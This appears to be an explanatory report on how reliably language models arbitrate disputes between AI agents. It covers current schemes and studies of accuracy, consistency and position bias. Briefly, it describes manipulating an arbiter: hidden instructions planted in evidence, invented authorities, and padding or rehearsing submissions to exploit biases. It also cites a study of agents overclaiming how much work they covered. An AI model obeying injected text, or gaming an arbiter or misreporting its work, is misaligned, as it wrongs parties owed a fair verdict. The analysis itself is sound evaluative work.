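# How reliable are language models as arbitrators of disputes between AI agents?

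## What does it mean for a language model to arbitrate between agents?

In arbitration, two parties agree to settle a dispute privately by having a neutral third person, the arbitrator, consider both sides and issue a binding decision, called an award. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes text as input and produces text in reply. Since 2025, companies and one large arbitration body have built or proposed services in which a language model does some or all of the arbitrator's work. Several of these services are meant for disputes between AI agents.

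An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a browser or a payment account, that pursues a task over many steps. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, distinguish such agents from their underlying models because agents run for a long time, remember past interactions and adapt their behaviour. Two agents on opposite sides of a deal may therefore run on the same model, or on models from the same family, which share a developer and a lineage of training, as successive Claude or Qwen models do.

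Agents already negotiate agreements, carry out services and move money, often without direct human involvement, according to the American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*. The volume is probably still small. Jeremy Fox-Geen of Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, says in American Banker's *Circle* that the demand "isn't here today", although Circle is building for it.

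### A dispute over 400 dollars

Suppose a buyer's agent orders a list of 2,000 customers from a seller's agent for $400. The contract requires "at least 95% valid addresses". The buyer's agent pays the money into escrow, where a third party or a program on a blockchain holds it until the buyer accepts the delivery or someone with authority decides who gets it.

When the list arrives, the buyer's agent sends a test message to every e-mail address, finds that 1,820 accept it, and reports that 91% are valid. The seller's agent checks that each address has the correct form and that its domain runs a mail server, and finds that 1,920 pass, or 96%. The contract requires 1,900 valid addresses. Both agents have counted correctly, but the contract doesn't define "valid".

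Part of this dispute can be settled by computation, since anyone with the list can rerun the seller's check, and 1,820 falls short while 1,920 does not. The arbiter has to interpret the contract to decide which of the two tests it requires, using the purpose of the purchase, the customs of the trade and whatever the agents wrote to each other while bargaining. Some facts also remain uncertain, because the record of bounced messages comes from the buyer's own agent, and some messages may have bounced only because mailboxes were full that day.

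*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft protocol for disputes over agent transactions, bases its procedure on this division. Code alone settles what it calls cryptographic disputes, such as whether a signature is genuine or an agent's authority had expired. Semantic disputes go to an arbitrator. The dispute over the address list fits one of the protocol's categories, which covers acceptance criteria that are missing, vague or contradictory. If the two agents had attached a checking function to the order, code could have settled the matter at delivery. The draft is one company's work in progress and has not been adopted as a standard.

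### How the model reaches a verdict

The arbiter is the language model, or panel of models, whose verdict settles the dispute. A typical service gives it a single text that begins with instructions on its role, the rules it must apply and the form its answer must take. The contract, the evidence and each party's submission follow in that order. The model generates its reasons and a verdict, sometimes with a number for its confidence, and ordinary software extracts the verdict and passes it to the escrow. In Stone's format the verdict is "release", "refund" or "partial". For the address list, "release" would send the 400 dollars to the seller and "refund" would return it to the buyer. A "partial" verdict might pay the seller 91/95 of the price, about 383 dollars.

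This arrangement differs from a hearing before a human in three ways. The model receives the rules and the parties' arguments in a single text. One party's submission has to come before the other's in that text. Unless the service gives the model tools, its only information about the case is what somebody put in the text.

Arbitova's *The arbiter* documents a small escrow service that works this way. Claude, Anthropic's model, receives the terms for verifying the work, the seller's delivery and the buyer's reason for disputing it, then proposes how to split the money, along with a confidence score. If the score is below 0.85, a human reviews the case before any money moves. Otherwise the service uses the operator's key to carry out the split. The listed inputs do not include a reply from the seller to the complaint, which a human arbitrator would normally want. The confidence threshold helps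 only if the model is less confident in the cases it gets wrong. Arbitova runs on a test network, and its operators acknowledge that it has not yet handled real disputes.

### What exists so far

The most developed scheme is the AI Arbitrator from the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit. In November 2025 the association opened it to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The association trained the system on its own construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to its *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025).

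The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure. Each side files its arguments and evidence within fixed periods of ten business days. The model summarises them, and the parties comment on the summaries. The system picks a human arbitrator from the association's roster and drafts an award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and then signs it. The model and the human arbitrator may consider only the parties' submissions.

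The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says, "Every award remains the human arbitrator's award, not the AI's." Under the rules, however, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI Arbitrator. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, they never see that draft or the model's analysis of the key issues. A party can therefore correct a bad summary of its case but cannot respond to how the model gets from the summary to an outcome. Checking that reasoning is left to the human reviewer, and a lawyer's commentary on Mondaq objects that the association has given no firm guidance on how closely the reviewer must look. The association reports that cases are 20–25% faster and at least 35% cheaper, but these figures do not measure how often the drafts are right.

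This scheme would be no use for the address list dispute because filing a claim costs $2,500, more than six times the sum at stake. Under Stone's draft, the fee would be $40 and a panel of AI arbitrators would have four hours to decide.

The association has a separate project for transactions between agents, the Legal Context Protocol, which it launched with the company Integra Ledger and others in June 2026. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes it as an open standard that lets agents find and verify the legal terms of a deal, including how to resolve disputes. In the example in the Legal Context Protocol's *In Practice*, a hospital group's purchasing agent buys a 185,000-dollar MRI scanner and the wrong equipment arrives. The protocol doesn't decide such disputes itself. According to the Legal Context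 Protocol's *Level 4*, it offers connections to arbitration, mediation or escrow and leaves the choice to those who deploy it. The American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* acknowledges that the protocol doesn't fix model mistakes or resolve doubts about an agent's authority. In the address list case, the protocol would be useful for preserving an agreed text of the contract, but the parties could still disagree about what "valid" means in that text.

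Circle plans to use AI jurors or arbitrators alongside human arbitrators on Arc, its blockchain network. They would examine contested work by an AI agent and decide whether to release the payment. Jeremy Allaire, Circle's chief executive, described the plan in an October 2026 interview reported in EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*. In another design, Internet Court, launched in July 2026, several models reach the verdict, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). Cognizant's *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes an arbiter made of ordinary code.

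| Scheme | Status | Who issues the verdict | Can an agent be a party? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Arbitrator, American Arbitration Association | Live | A human arbitrator, from the model's draft | The rules make no provision for it |
| Legal Context Protocol | Published standard | Whatever forum the deal names | Agents transact for people and organisations |
| Escrow arbiter, Arbitova | Test network only | The operator's key, on a model's proposal or after human review | The design has agent-to-agent payments in view |
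| ADRP, Stone | Draft | AI panel up to 1,000 dollars, human panel above | No, only the agent's principal |
| Arc project, Circle | Plan | AI and human arbitrators, division of roles not announced | Agents could hire and be hired; standing not announced |

The last column does not show a disagreement about who should be responsible for a deal. Stone lets an agent flag a problem, but only its principal, the person or firm it acts for, can file a dispute. Leibo and colleagues see a case for holding some agents themselves responsible, especially those whose owners are dead or untraceable. They point to maritime law, which lets a court seize a ship when its owner is out of reach. Who writes the submissions matters most for judging an arbiter's reliability, so "party" here means the agent that brings or answers the claim, even where the law would treat the principal as the party.

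### The human signature

The association has legal reasons to keep a person at the end of the process. In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because an AI tool had invented every legal authority in it. The arbitrator said he had reasoned through the case himself and used the tool only to add citations. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026), the court accepted that AI may assist an arbitrator but held that it must not drive the decision. French law goes further and allows only natural persons to be arbitrators.

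US law on AI arbitrators is unsettled. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), law professor Amy Schmitz calls it questionable whether federal law would enforce an award that no human had approved. California's legislature passed a bill on the subject on 1 September 2026, according to Internet For Lawyers' *California Passes Law Governing Attorney Use of Generative AI* (2026). The version sent to the governor still barred arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*.

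Escrow weakens this protection. A winner normally needs a court when the loser refuses to pay. But if the money is already in escrow, the verdict moves it at once, and the loser has to sue to get it back, which few people would do for 400 dollars. On Arbitova's system nobody can reverse the transfer, although the operators may choose to compensate a party they think the arbiter wronged. A model's verdict can therefore be final in practice even where no court would have enforced it, and for small sums between agents it usually will be.

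### Why grading is not arbitrating

Most of the evidence on how language models judge comes from grading benchmark answers rather than from arbitration. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or assignments that researchers use to measure models. When an assignment has no single right answer, researchers often ask a second model, called a language-model judge, to score the answers or pick the better of two. Much is known about how these judges behave because researchers can run them thousands of times and compare their choices with those of human raters.

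The texts such a judge grades usually come from models that were answering somebody's question and had no stake in the grade. The seller's agent writes for the arbiter, and 400 dollars depend on the result, so it has a reason to exploit the arbiter's biases. In a benchmark, the length of answers varies more or less by accident, but a party that knows the judge favors long answers will pad its submission on purpose.

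Parties can also test their cases before they file them. The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator, powered by the AI Arbitrator, shows lawyers how a neutral arbitrator might analyse their case. In *Arbitration*, a note from the law firm Dechert, Lerner advises practitioners to consider using a simulator to test what the system can do. Parties can sensibly use one to find out whether their claim is weak, but they can also learn which wording wins. An agent with access to the arbiter's underlying model could try hundreds of versions of the same argument overnight. According to the commentary on Mondaq, parties are likely to study which style and formatting persuade the machine, and the advantage may go to those with money.

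An arbiter may also have to rule on facts it cannot check. A judge grading a piece of mathematics can work through the problem itself, but an arbiter cannot work out by reasoning whether a mailbox was full last Tuesday. It has to decide whose record to believe, and who loses if neither record is convincing. It also has to decide whether the seller delivered what the contract required, rather than which text is better, as a grader does. A grader may properly reward clearer writing, but in a dispute the party that writes less clearly may have the better claim.

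Applying a finding from grading to arbitration requires an argument, and the conclusion will differ between findings. The order of two texts can influence a model in much the same way in both tasks, because both put the texts into one prompt. It is less clear whether a model's preference for its own style would affect arbitration. A contract and a set of logs might outweigh that preference, but in a close dispute style might be the only difference between the parties. Arbitration has some advantages over grading, because the contract supplies a standard and each side has a strong incentive to point out the other's mistakes. However, a model's accuracy on questions with checkable answers probably overstates how reliably it would arbitrate disputes over contested facts.

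### Four requirements

Accuracy is the share of disputes in which the arbiter reaches the verdict that the contract, properly read, requires on the true facts. To measure it, researchers need a reference verdict, normally from human experts. Two competent experts might disagree about the meaning of a term such as "valid", and for such disputes an accuracy figure partly measures how often the arbiter agrees with the reading the researchers adopted.

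An arbiter is stable if its verdict stays the same when nothing relevant changes, for instance when the service runs the case again or swaps the order of the submissions. Instability limits accuracy. If every dispute has two possible outcomes, one of them right, and two runs disagree in 20% of disputes, then exactly one run is wrong in each of those disputes, so average accuracy across the runs cannot exceed 90%. In general, if the verdict flips in a share *r* of cases, average accuracy is at most 1 − *r*/2. A stable arbiter can still be inaccurate, since one that always refunds the buyer is perfectly stable but wrong whenever the seller should win.

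An arbiter is impartial if, given the same evidence and contract, its verdict does not depend on who the parties are or which models they run on. An arbiter that decides 90% of cases correctly can still be partial if all its mistakes go against one class of party, such as sellers, who would then have good reason to refuse it.

An arbiter resists manipulation if a party cannot change its verdict with material that has no proper bearing on the facts or the contract, such as an invented authority or an instruction to the arbiter hidden in the delivered list. Tests with honest submissions are a poor measure of this, because an arbiter might be accurate, stable and impartial over a thousand such cases and still change its verdict when a seller's agent finds the right sentence to manipulate it.

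## How often do model arbiters decide correctly and consistently?

Almost no record exists of model arbiters deciding live disputes. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator had not issued an award as of March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The closest evidence comes from two experiments in which researchers gave real disputes to models.

### Disputed bets on Polymarket

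Polymarket is a website where people bet on events such as elections and sports matches. Each market's written rules define what counts as the event happening. Once the event is over, a participant proposes an outcome and puts up a bond. The proposal stands unless someone challenges it in time, in which case holders of a digital token called UMA vote on the outcome, and larger holders have more votes. These disputes resemble those between agents in that money depends on the result and the argument is often about what a word in the rules means.

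Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, collected 259 markets that users had disputed and that had since reached a final result. They gave five models with web search the details of each market and Polymarket's rules, and told them to use only information from before the vote. Each model answered three times per market, and its majority answer counted as its verdict.

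| Model | Agreement with the vote | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

The search version of GPT-4o repeated its own decisions far more often than GPT-4o did, but matched the vote less often. So even in this small group, consistency is a poor guide to agreement with the vote. All five models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the results are more useful for what they suggest about the task than as a measure of current ability.

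The 89.58% figure measures agreement with the vote, which is itself a doubtful standard, so it should not be read as accuracy. One market asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and people who had bet over 200 million dollars in total disagreed about whether that was a suit. The token holders voted "no". Traders complained that a few large holders controlled the outcome, which UMA's co-founder denied. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that large holders can influence results and a result can differ from what actually happened. In a market on the 2024 world blitz chess championship, for example, two players were winners but the market could pay out on only one. The voters may therefore be wrong whether or not a model agrees with them.

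The models may also have seen the answer in their search results, because news reports of a famous dispute usually mention how it ended. Wen and colleagues told the models to ignore later information but describe no filter that would have kept it out.

The paper also does not correct for chance or report how many of the markets ended in "no". If 70% did, a program that always answered "no" would match the vote about as often as the weakest model did.

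Finally, the models looked for evidence themselves, and nobody argued a case before them. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can research a public event and apply written rules to it, but not whether it can choose between private logs from two parties that each want the money.

A second experiment gives some idea of how much search conditions matter. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange whose staff decide the outcomes. Every model received the same set of up to ten web sources, and the search tool excluded anything published more than a day after the market's resolution date. The best single model, DeepSeek V3, was right on 82.42% of questions, compared with the 59% that always answering "no" would have scored.

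That is lower than the best Polymarket result, even though Kota's questions were ordinary and disputed ones should be harder. This is a reason to suspect that later information inflated the Polymarket figures, but the comparison can't prove it because the models and search tools also differed.

Accuracy also varied by subject, exceeding 92% on sports and financial questions but falling below 67% on questions about cryptocurrency and companies. Kota cites a similar pattern in an earlier system from Chainlink Labs, which reached 99.7% on sports and 84–85% on politics and cryptocurrency. An arbiter's overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on the mix of cases. Disputes between agents over a published fact, such as a closing price, probably resemble the sports questions, but ordinary code can often settle those. The dispute over the address list probably resembles the harder questions.

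### Customers against an exchange

Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends some of its customers' claims to Kleros, a platform where randomly selected online jurors decide disputes. The claims concern matters such as unauthorised withdrawals and card charges. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean gave 99 of them to language models, along with the decision rules the jurors had used. They describe the results in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*.

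ChatGPT 5.5 found for the consumer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. Claude's total was closer to the jurors', though the article doesn't give the jurors' number. When the researchers ran the same claims through the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, it reached the same decision as Opus 4.7 in 88 of the 99 cases. Of the other 11, ten switched from the consumer to the platform and one switched the other way, which raised the platform's share of wins from 86% to 95%.

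Ast, George and Dean attribute the change to the burden of proof, the rule that decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. One customer disputed a charge of about 60 dollars on a card dormant since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence linking the charge to the customer. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong case of fraud. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove the claim and had not. This explanation relies on the models' written reasons, which may not be what produced the verdicts.

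The burden of proof could decide the address list dispute too. An arbiter that puts a heavy burden on the claimant, here the buyer's agent, would release the 400 dollars to the seller, while one that expects the seller to prove delivery might refund the buyer. The contract could assign the burden in one sentence. If it doesn't, the outcome may depend on which version of the model the service is running.

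The experiment doesn't measure accuracy because it has no independent set of correct verdicts, so the fall in consumer wins from 14 to 5 might be an improvement or a deterioration. All three authors hold positions at Kleros (Ast founded and runs it), and the article recommends panels of several models, which are close to the panels of people Kleros already uses. The data are available, so others can at least check the counts.

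### Correcting for chance

Agreement of 88.9% between two versions of Claude sounds high. However, both versions found for the platform in most cases, and two arbiters that usually favour the same side will often agree even if they pick their exceptions at random. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that removes the part expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the two actually agree, and *p*ₑ is the share in which they would agree if each kept its own overall rate of consumer and platform wins but distributed them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The counts for the Lemon claims are:

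| | Opus 4.8: consumer | Opus 4.8: platform | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7: consumer | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Opus 4.7: platform | 1 | 84 | 85 |
| Total | 5 | 94 | 99 |

The two versions agreed in 88 of 99 cases, or 0.8889. By chance, both would find for the consumer in (14/99) × (5/99) = 0.0071 of cases and for the platform in (85/99) × (94/99) = 0.8152, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is about 0.8224. Kappa is (0.8889 − 0.8224) / (1 − 0.8224), or about 0.37.

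Kappa is very sensitive to a handful of cases when one side nearly always wins, but the counts support the same reading. Both versions found for the consumer in only 4 of the 15 cases where at least one did, so the choice of version mattered a lot for a customer with a plausible claim. ChatGPT and Opus 4.7 agreed no more closely. Even if all three of ChatGPT's decisions for the consumer were among Opus 4.7's 14, which the article doesn't report, kappa for that pair would be only about 0.32.

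Kappa also doesn't measure the direction of changes, and here 10 of the 11 changed cases moved towards the platform. If the two versions differed only by random variation between runs, each changed case would be equally likely to move towards the consumer or the platform. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1, in either direction, would then be 2 × (1 + 11) / 2¹¹, or about 0.012 (an exact sign test). Random variation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the shift towards the platform. The size of the shift is much less certain, because there are only 11 changed cases, all from one company.

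### Accuracy on benchmarks

Benchmarks lack parties with something at stake, but they provide far more data. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language-model judges from nine developers on three benchmarks in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers, with human experts' opinions about which was better. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, including problems in mathematics and coding. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs, each with one preferred and one rejected answer.

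Raw agreement with the reference labels was always higher than kappa. The gap was 34 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench, and averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. On MT-Bench, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 matched the experts 84.8% of the time but had a kappa of 0.489.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it for MT-Bench. With three equally likely outcomes (either answer wins, or they tie), chance agreement is one third, so raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78. Their raw figure excludes every comparison that the experts called a tie, and those comparisons probably account for much of the remaining gap. Ties are the closest benchmark equivalent of evenly balanced disputes, so an arbitration service that leaves out close cases when reporting its accuracy will look considerably better than it is.

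A judge's rank also depended on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all three benchmarks. Some of these changes in rank mean little, because the kappas on MT-Bench all lay between 0.376 and 0.511, so a tiny difference could move a model several places. On JudgeBench they ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. MT-Bench also measures agreement with experts' preferences, whereas JudgeBench measures whether the judge picks the correct answer, so a good score on MT-Bench is weak evidence that a model would find the facts in a dispute.

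Opus 4.6 had one of the best results on JudgeBench, with 95.6% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.875. Extended reasoning was turned off, as it was for most of the judges that offer it. Newer models also tended to do better than older ones from the same developer. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.309, GPT-4.1 had 0.487 and GPT-5.4 had 0.606. Accuracy has clearly improved on questions that a model can check by working through the problem. But the Lemon experiment suggests that a new version may also change who wins cases that can't be settled by calculation.

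### The same case, run twice

A language model can give different verdicts on identical cases even when a service fixes the model version and sets the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each word, and at zero it should always pick the most likely one. One suspected cause of the variation is tiny rounding differences that depend on what else the provider's computers are processing at the same moment, but the studies of judges here measured the effect without isolating its cause.

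In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, with the version fixed and the temperature at zero. Repeating the comparison changed the outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point out of 100 because the changes nearly cancelled out. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. An operator that tracked only how often buyers and sellers win would not notice this instability, but parties in the affected cases would win or lose money because of it. If an arbiter's verdicts flipped this often, its average accuracy could not exceed 1 − 0.212/2, or 89.4%.

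Other judges are more consistent than GPT-4.1, which is an old model. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, two runs of the same judge gave different verdicts in 0.13% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was between 5% and 10%, depending on the benchmark. Ayyagari did not prevent the cloud service from reusing stored answers, so the true rates of disagreement may be somewhat higher.

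The most relevant test for arbitration comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 examined 774 reviews in which an agent had not covered every file, and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it or claimed full coverage. An arbiter makes a similar judgment when a buyer says an agent's work was incomplete. Over eight runs, all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about whether an agent had claimed full coverage or just not mentioned the gap.

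Smaller tests found a similar range of consistency. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language-model judge called Luna gave the same answer both times on 71 of 82 items. Decision models, which return a choice with a probability, were more consistent. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five of them twice on 50 items. Four repeated every decision, and the fifth repeated 96%.

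Rerunning a model changes its verdict mainly in close cases. Yorke found that a rerun of GPT-4.1 changed the outcome 43.4% of the time when the model had rated two answers exactly level, and about 5% of the time when it had a strong preference. Ayyagari found that most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts never changed over ten runs, but for those that did, two runs differed about 40% of the time. This is probably a problem for arbiters, because the disputes that reach them should be closer than average. Parties have less reason to fight over an obvious case, and code can deal with some of the rest.

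The Polymarket data are somewhat reassuring, since every case was a real dispute. In three runs, Qwen Max split two to one on 10 of the 259 markets. Two of the three pairs of runs disagree in such a split, so two runs picked at random would differ on about 2.6% of markets. The figure is 8.2% for DeepSeek V3.1 and nearly a quarter for GPT-4o.

The judge's instructions also affect its verdicts. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the original instructions, about 7 percentage points more than reruns alone would explain. Another version asked for a verdict without any reasoning and dropped several other instructions. Its verdicts were much more repeatable, changing on 5.6% of prompts, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. An operator who made an arbiter more consistent this way could end up with many more split awards.

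Running a case several times and taking the majority verdict is an obvious remedy for random variation. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare closely matched answers 50 times each at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, and on one question 56% did. A majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50, and 11 calls to a small model cost very little compared with a 400-dollar dispute.

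But repetition only recovers the answer the model usually gives. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on JudgeBench but had one of the lowest kappas with the correct answers (0.289), partly because the order of the two answers strongly influenced it. Running such a model 11 times would mostly repeat the same mistakes.

### How often human arbitrators disagree

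Human arbitrators often disagree with one another too. Thornton and Zirkel (1990), in *The Consistency and Predictability of Grievance Arbitration Awards*, gave 177 labour arbitrators six hypothetical cases, three about a dismissal and three about the meaning of a contract. In one case of each type, a little over 70% agreed on the award. In the other four, agreement was below 57%. At that level, two arbitrators chosen at random would reach the same award at most about half the time.

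A 2002 survey, published in *Construction Arbitration* (2018), described a building dispute to people in the industry and asked them to decide it. Of the 429 who replied, 142 had served as arbitrators. All parties to the dispute accepted that a subcontractor had lost 60,000 dollars through a delay that wasn't its fault, and 94% of respondents awarded it that amount. They disagreed sharply over who should pay: 35% charged at least the full sum to the owner, 18% charged it to the general contractor, and 34% split it equally between the two. Two respondents chosen at random would have agreed on this less than 30% of the time. Those who had served as arbitrators were similarly divided, at 35%, 18% and 39%. Respondents had to decide by fairness rather than by contract or law, which probably increased the disagreement.

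These figures measure agreement between different people, so they are more comparable to agreement between different models than to how often one model changes its own verdict. Yorke found kappas of 0.435 to 0.549 between GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.763 between repeated runs of GPT-4.1. But the human studies used hypothetical disputes with room for disagreement, while the models compared chatbot answers, so these results can't show whether models or people are more consistent on the same case.

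In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 exam answers using the official marking rules. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement like kappa that allows more than two raters, was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among three leading models.

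The whole difference came from five answers to one question. On the other ten, the two groups were equally consistent, with an alpha of 0.75. The marking rules did not cover answers that reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of 10, and the third gave 1 or 2. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks in or near the more generous range. None consistently took the stricter view, although a qualified examiner held it.

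The sample is tiny, but it suggests that models can agree with one another because they fill a gap in the rules the same way, even when other readings are legitimate. If human arbitrators heard a thousand disputes over an undefined word like "valid", some would probably accept the seller's test and others the buyer's. A single model might accept the same test nearly every time. Its verdicts would be easier to predict, but if it chose the wrong reading, nearly every party that should have won would lose.

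## Does the order or length of the submissions change the verdict?

One party's submission has to come first in the arbiter's prompt, and with some models its place there is enough to decide the case. Researchers measure this by giving a judge the same two texts twice, once in each order. Position bias is the distance between the first text's win rate and one half:

*b* = |P(first text wins) − 0.5|

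Each text appears first once, so differences in quality cancel out. A judge unaffected by order would score 0, and one that always chose the text in the same position would score 0.5. The reversal rate is the share of pairs in which swapping the order changes the winner.

A low bias doesn't guarantee a low reversal rate. Suppose swapping the two submissions changes a judge's verdict in 20% of cases. If the judge favours whichever text comes first in half of those cases and whichever comes second in the other half, its bias is zero.

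Norman and colleagues measured position bias in all 21 of their judges on MT-Bench, and reversal rates in 17 of them. Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

| Judge | Position bias, MT-Bench | Reversal rate, MT-Bench | Reversal rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | not measured | not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
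| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Newer models are not necessarily less biased. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, has nearly twice the bias of GPT-4o (0.045), which is almost two years older. Reversals were more common on the harder benchmark, averaging 17.3% on JudgeBench against 9.9% on MT-Bench, but for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the rate fell to about 2% on JudgeBench. A judge that can work out the correct answer to a JudgeBench question probably relies less on position, and some of these models might do better with extended reasoning turned on. The figures give only the size of each bias, not whether the judge favours the first or second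 text.

### Telling bias from noise

A reversal doesn't prove bias, because some language models change their verdicts even when the input stays the same. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compares two simple models of a judge to distinguish bias from this inconsistency.

Suppose first that the judge responds only to content, but unreliably. It prefers text X with probability *p*, independently in each order. It reverses if it picks X and then Y, or Y and then X, so the reversal rate is

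*R* = *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is largest when *p* is one half, where it equals 50%. Noise of this kind can never push the reversal rate any higher.

Now suppose that the judge ignores content and picks whichever text comes first with probability *q*. Swapping the texts changes the winner if the judge picks the first place both times or the second place both times, so

*R* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

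If a judge ignores the content of the submissions, swapping their order reverses its verdict at least 50% of the time, and this rate approaches 100% as the judge favors one position more strongly. A reversal rate above 50% is therefore evidence of position bias.

Awuni and colleagues had models from four open families compare answers to 194 prompts in both orders, and the verdict reversed in 55.4% of the pairs. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma 2, 53.4% for Yi 1.5, 47.3% for Llama 3.1 and 42.1% for Qwen 2.5. Solving the second formula for *q* gives ½(1 + √(2*R* − 1)). This is the larger root, chosen because the panel as a whole favoured the first text. For Gemma, *q* is ½(1 + √0.576), so if it followed position alone, it picked the first text about 88% of the time. The figure for Yi is about 63%.

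Llama and Qwen are below 50%, where the reversal rate can't separate noise from mild bias. The direction of the reversals can. Let *f* be the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first place both times, and *s* the share in which it picks the second place both times. Under the noise model, the two are equal. Leaving ties aside, a pair that doesn't reverse gives one win to each place, so

*R* = *f* + *s*  and  *b* = |*f* − *s*| / 2

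The panel chose the first text in 77.8% of its judgments, so *f* − *s* is about 55.6%. The reversal rate is almost the same, at 55.4%, so *s* must be close to zero (ties probably explain the small mismatch). Nearly all the reversed pairs therefore went to whichever text came first, which suggests that Llama and Qwen were also choosing by position.

The same formulas imply that the reversal rate must be at least twice the bias, but the figures from Norman and colleagues don't satisfy this. Qwen 3 8B's bias of 0.192 would require reversals on at least 38.4% of MT-Bench pairs, but the reported rate is 18.9%. The two columns must be based on different counting methods, perhaps for ties. Each is still useful for comparing judges, but calculating one from the other would be a mistake.

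Reversals limit accuracy just as changes between reruns do. If each pair has one right answer, a judge that reverses its verdict on 78.8% of pairs, as Gemma did, can average at most 60.6% accuracy over the two orders (1 − 0.788/2). Gemma 2 is a small model from 2024 and would be a poor choice of arbiter today. The answers were also close in quality, which made reversals more likely. Two human annotators agreed on only 66.5% of a sample of 400 pairs.

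### Why repeating a case doesn't reveal the bias

A judge that always chose the first text would pass any test of repeatability while ignoring the merits. The two judges that Norman and colleagues found most repeatable on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also had the two largest position biases. Their self-agreement across runs was 0.992 and 0.988, where 1 is perfect.

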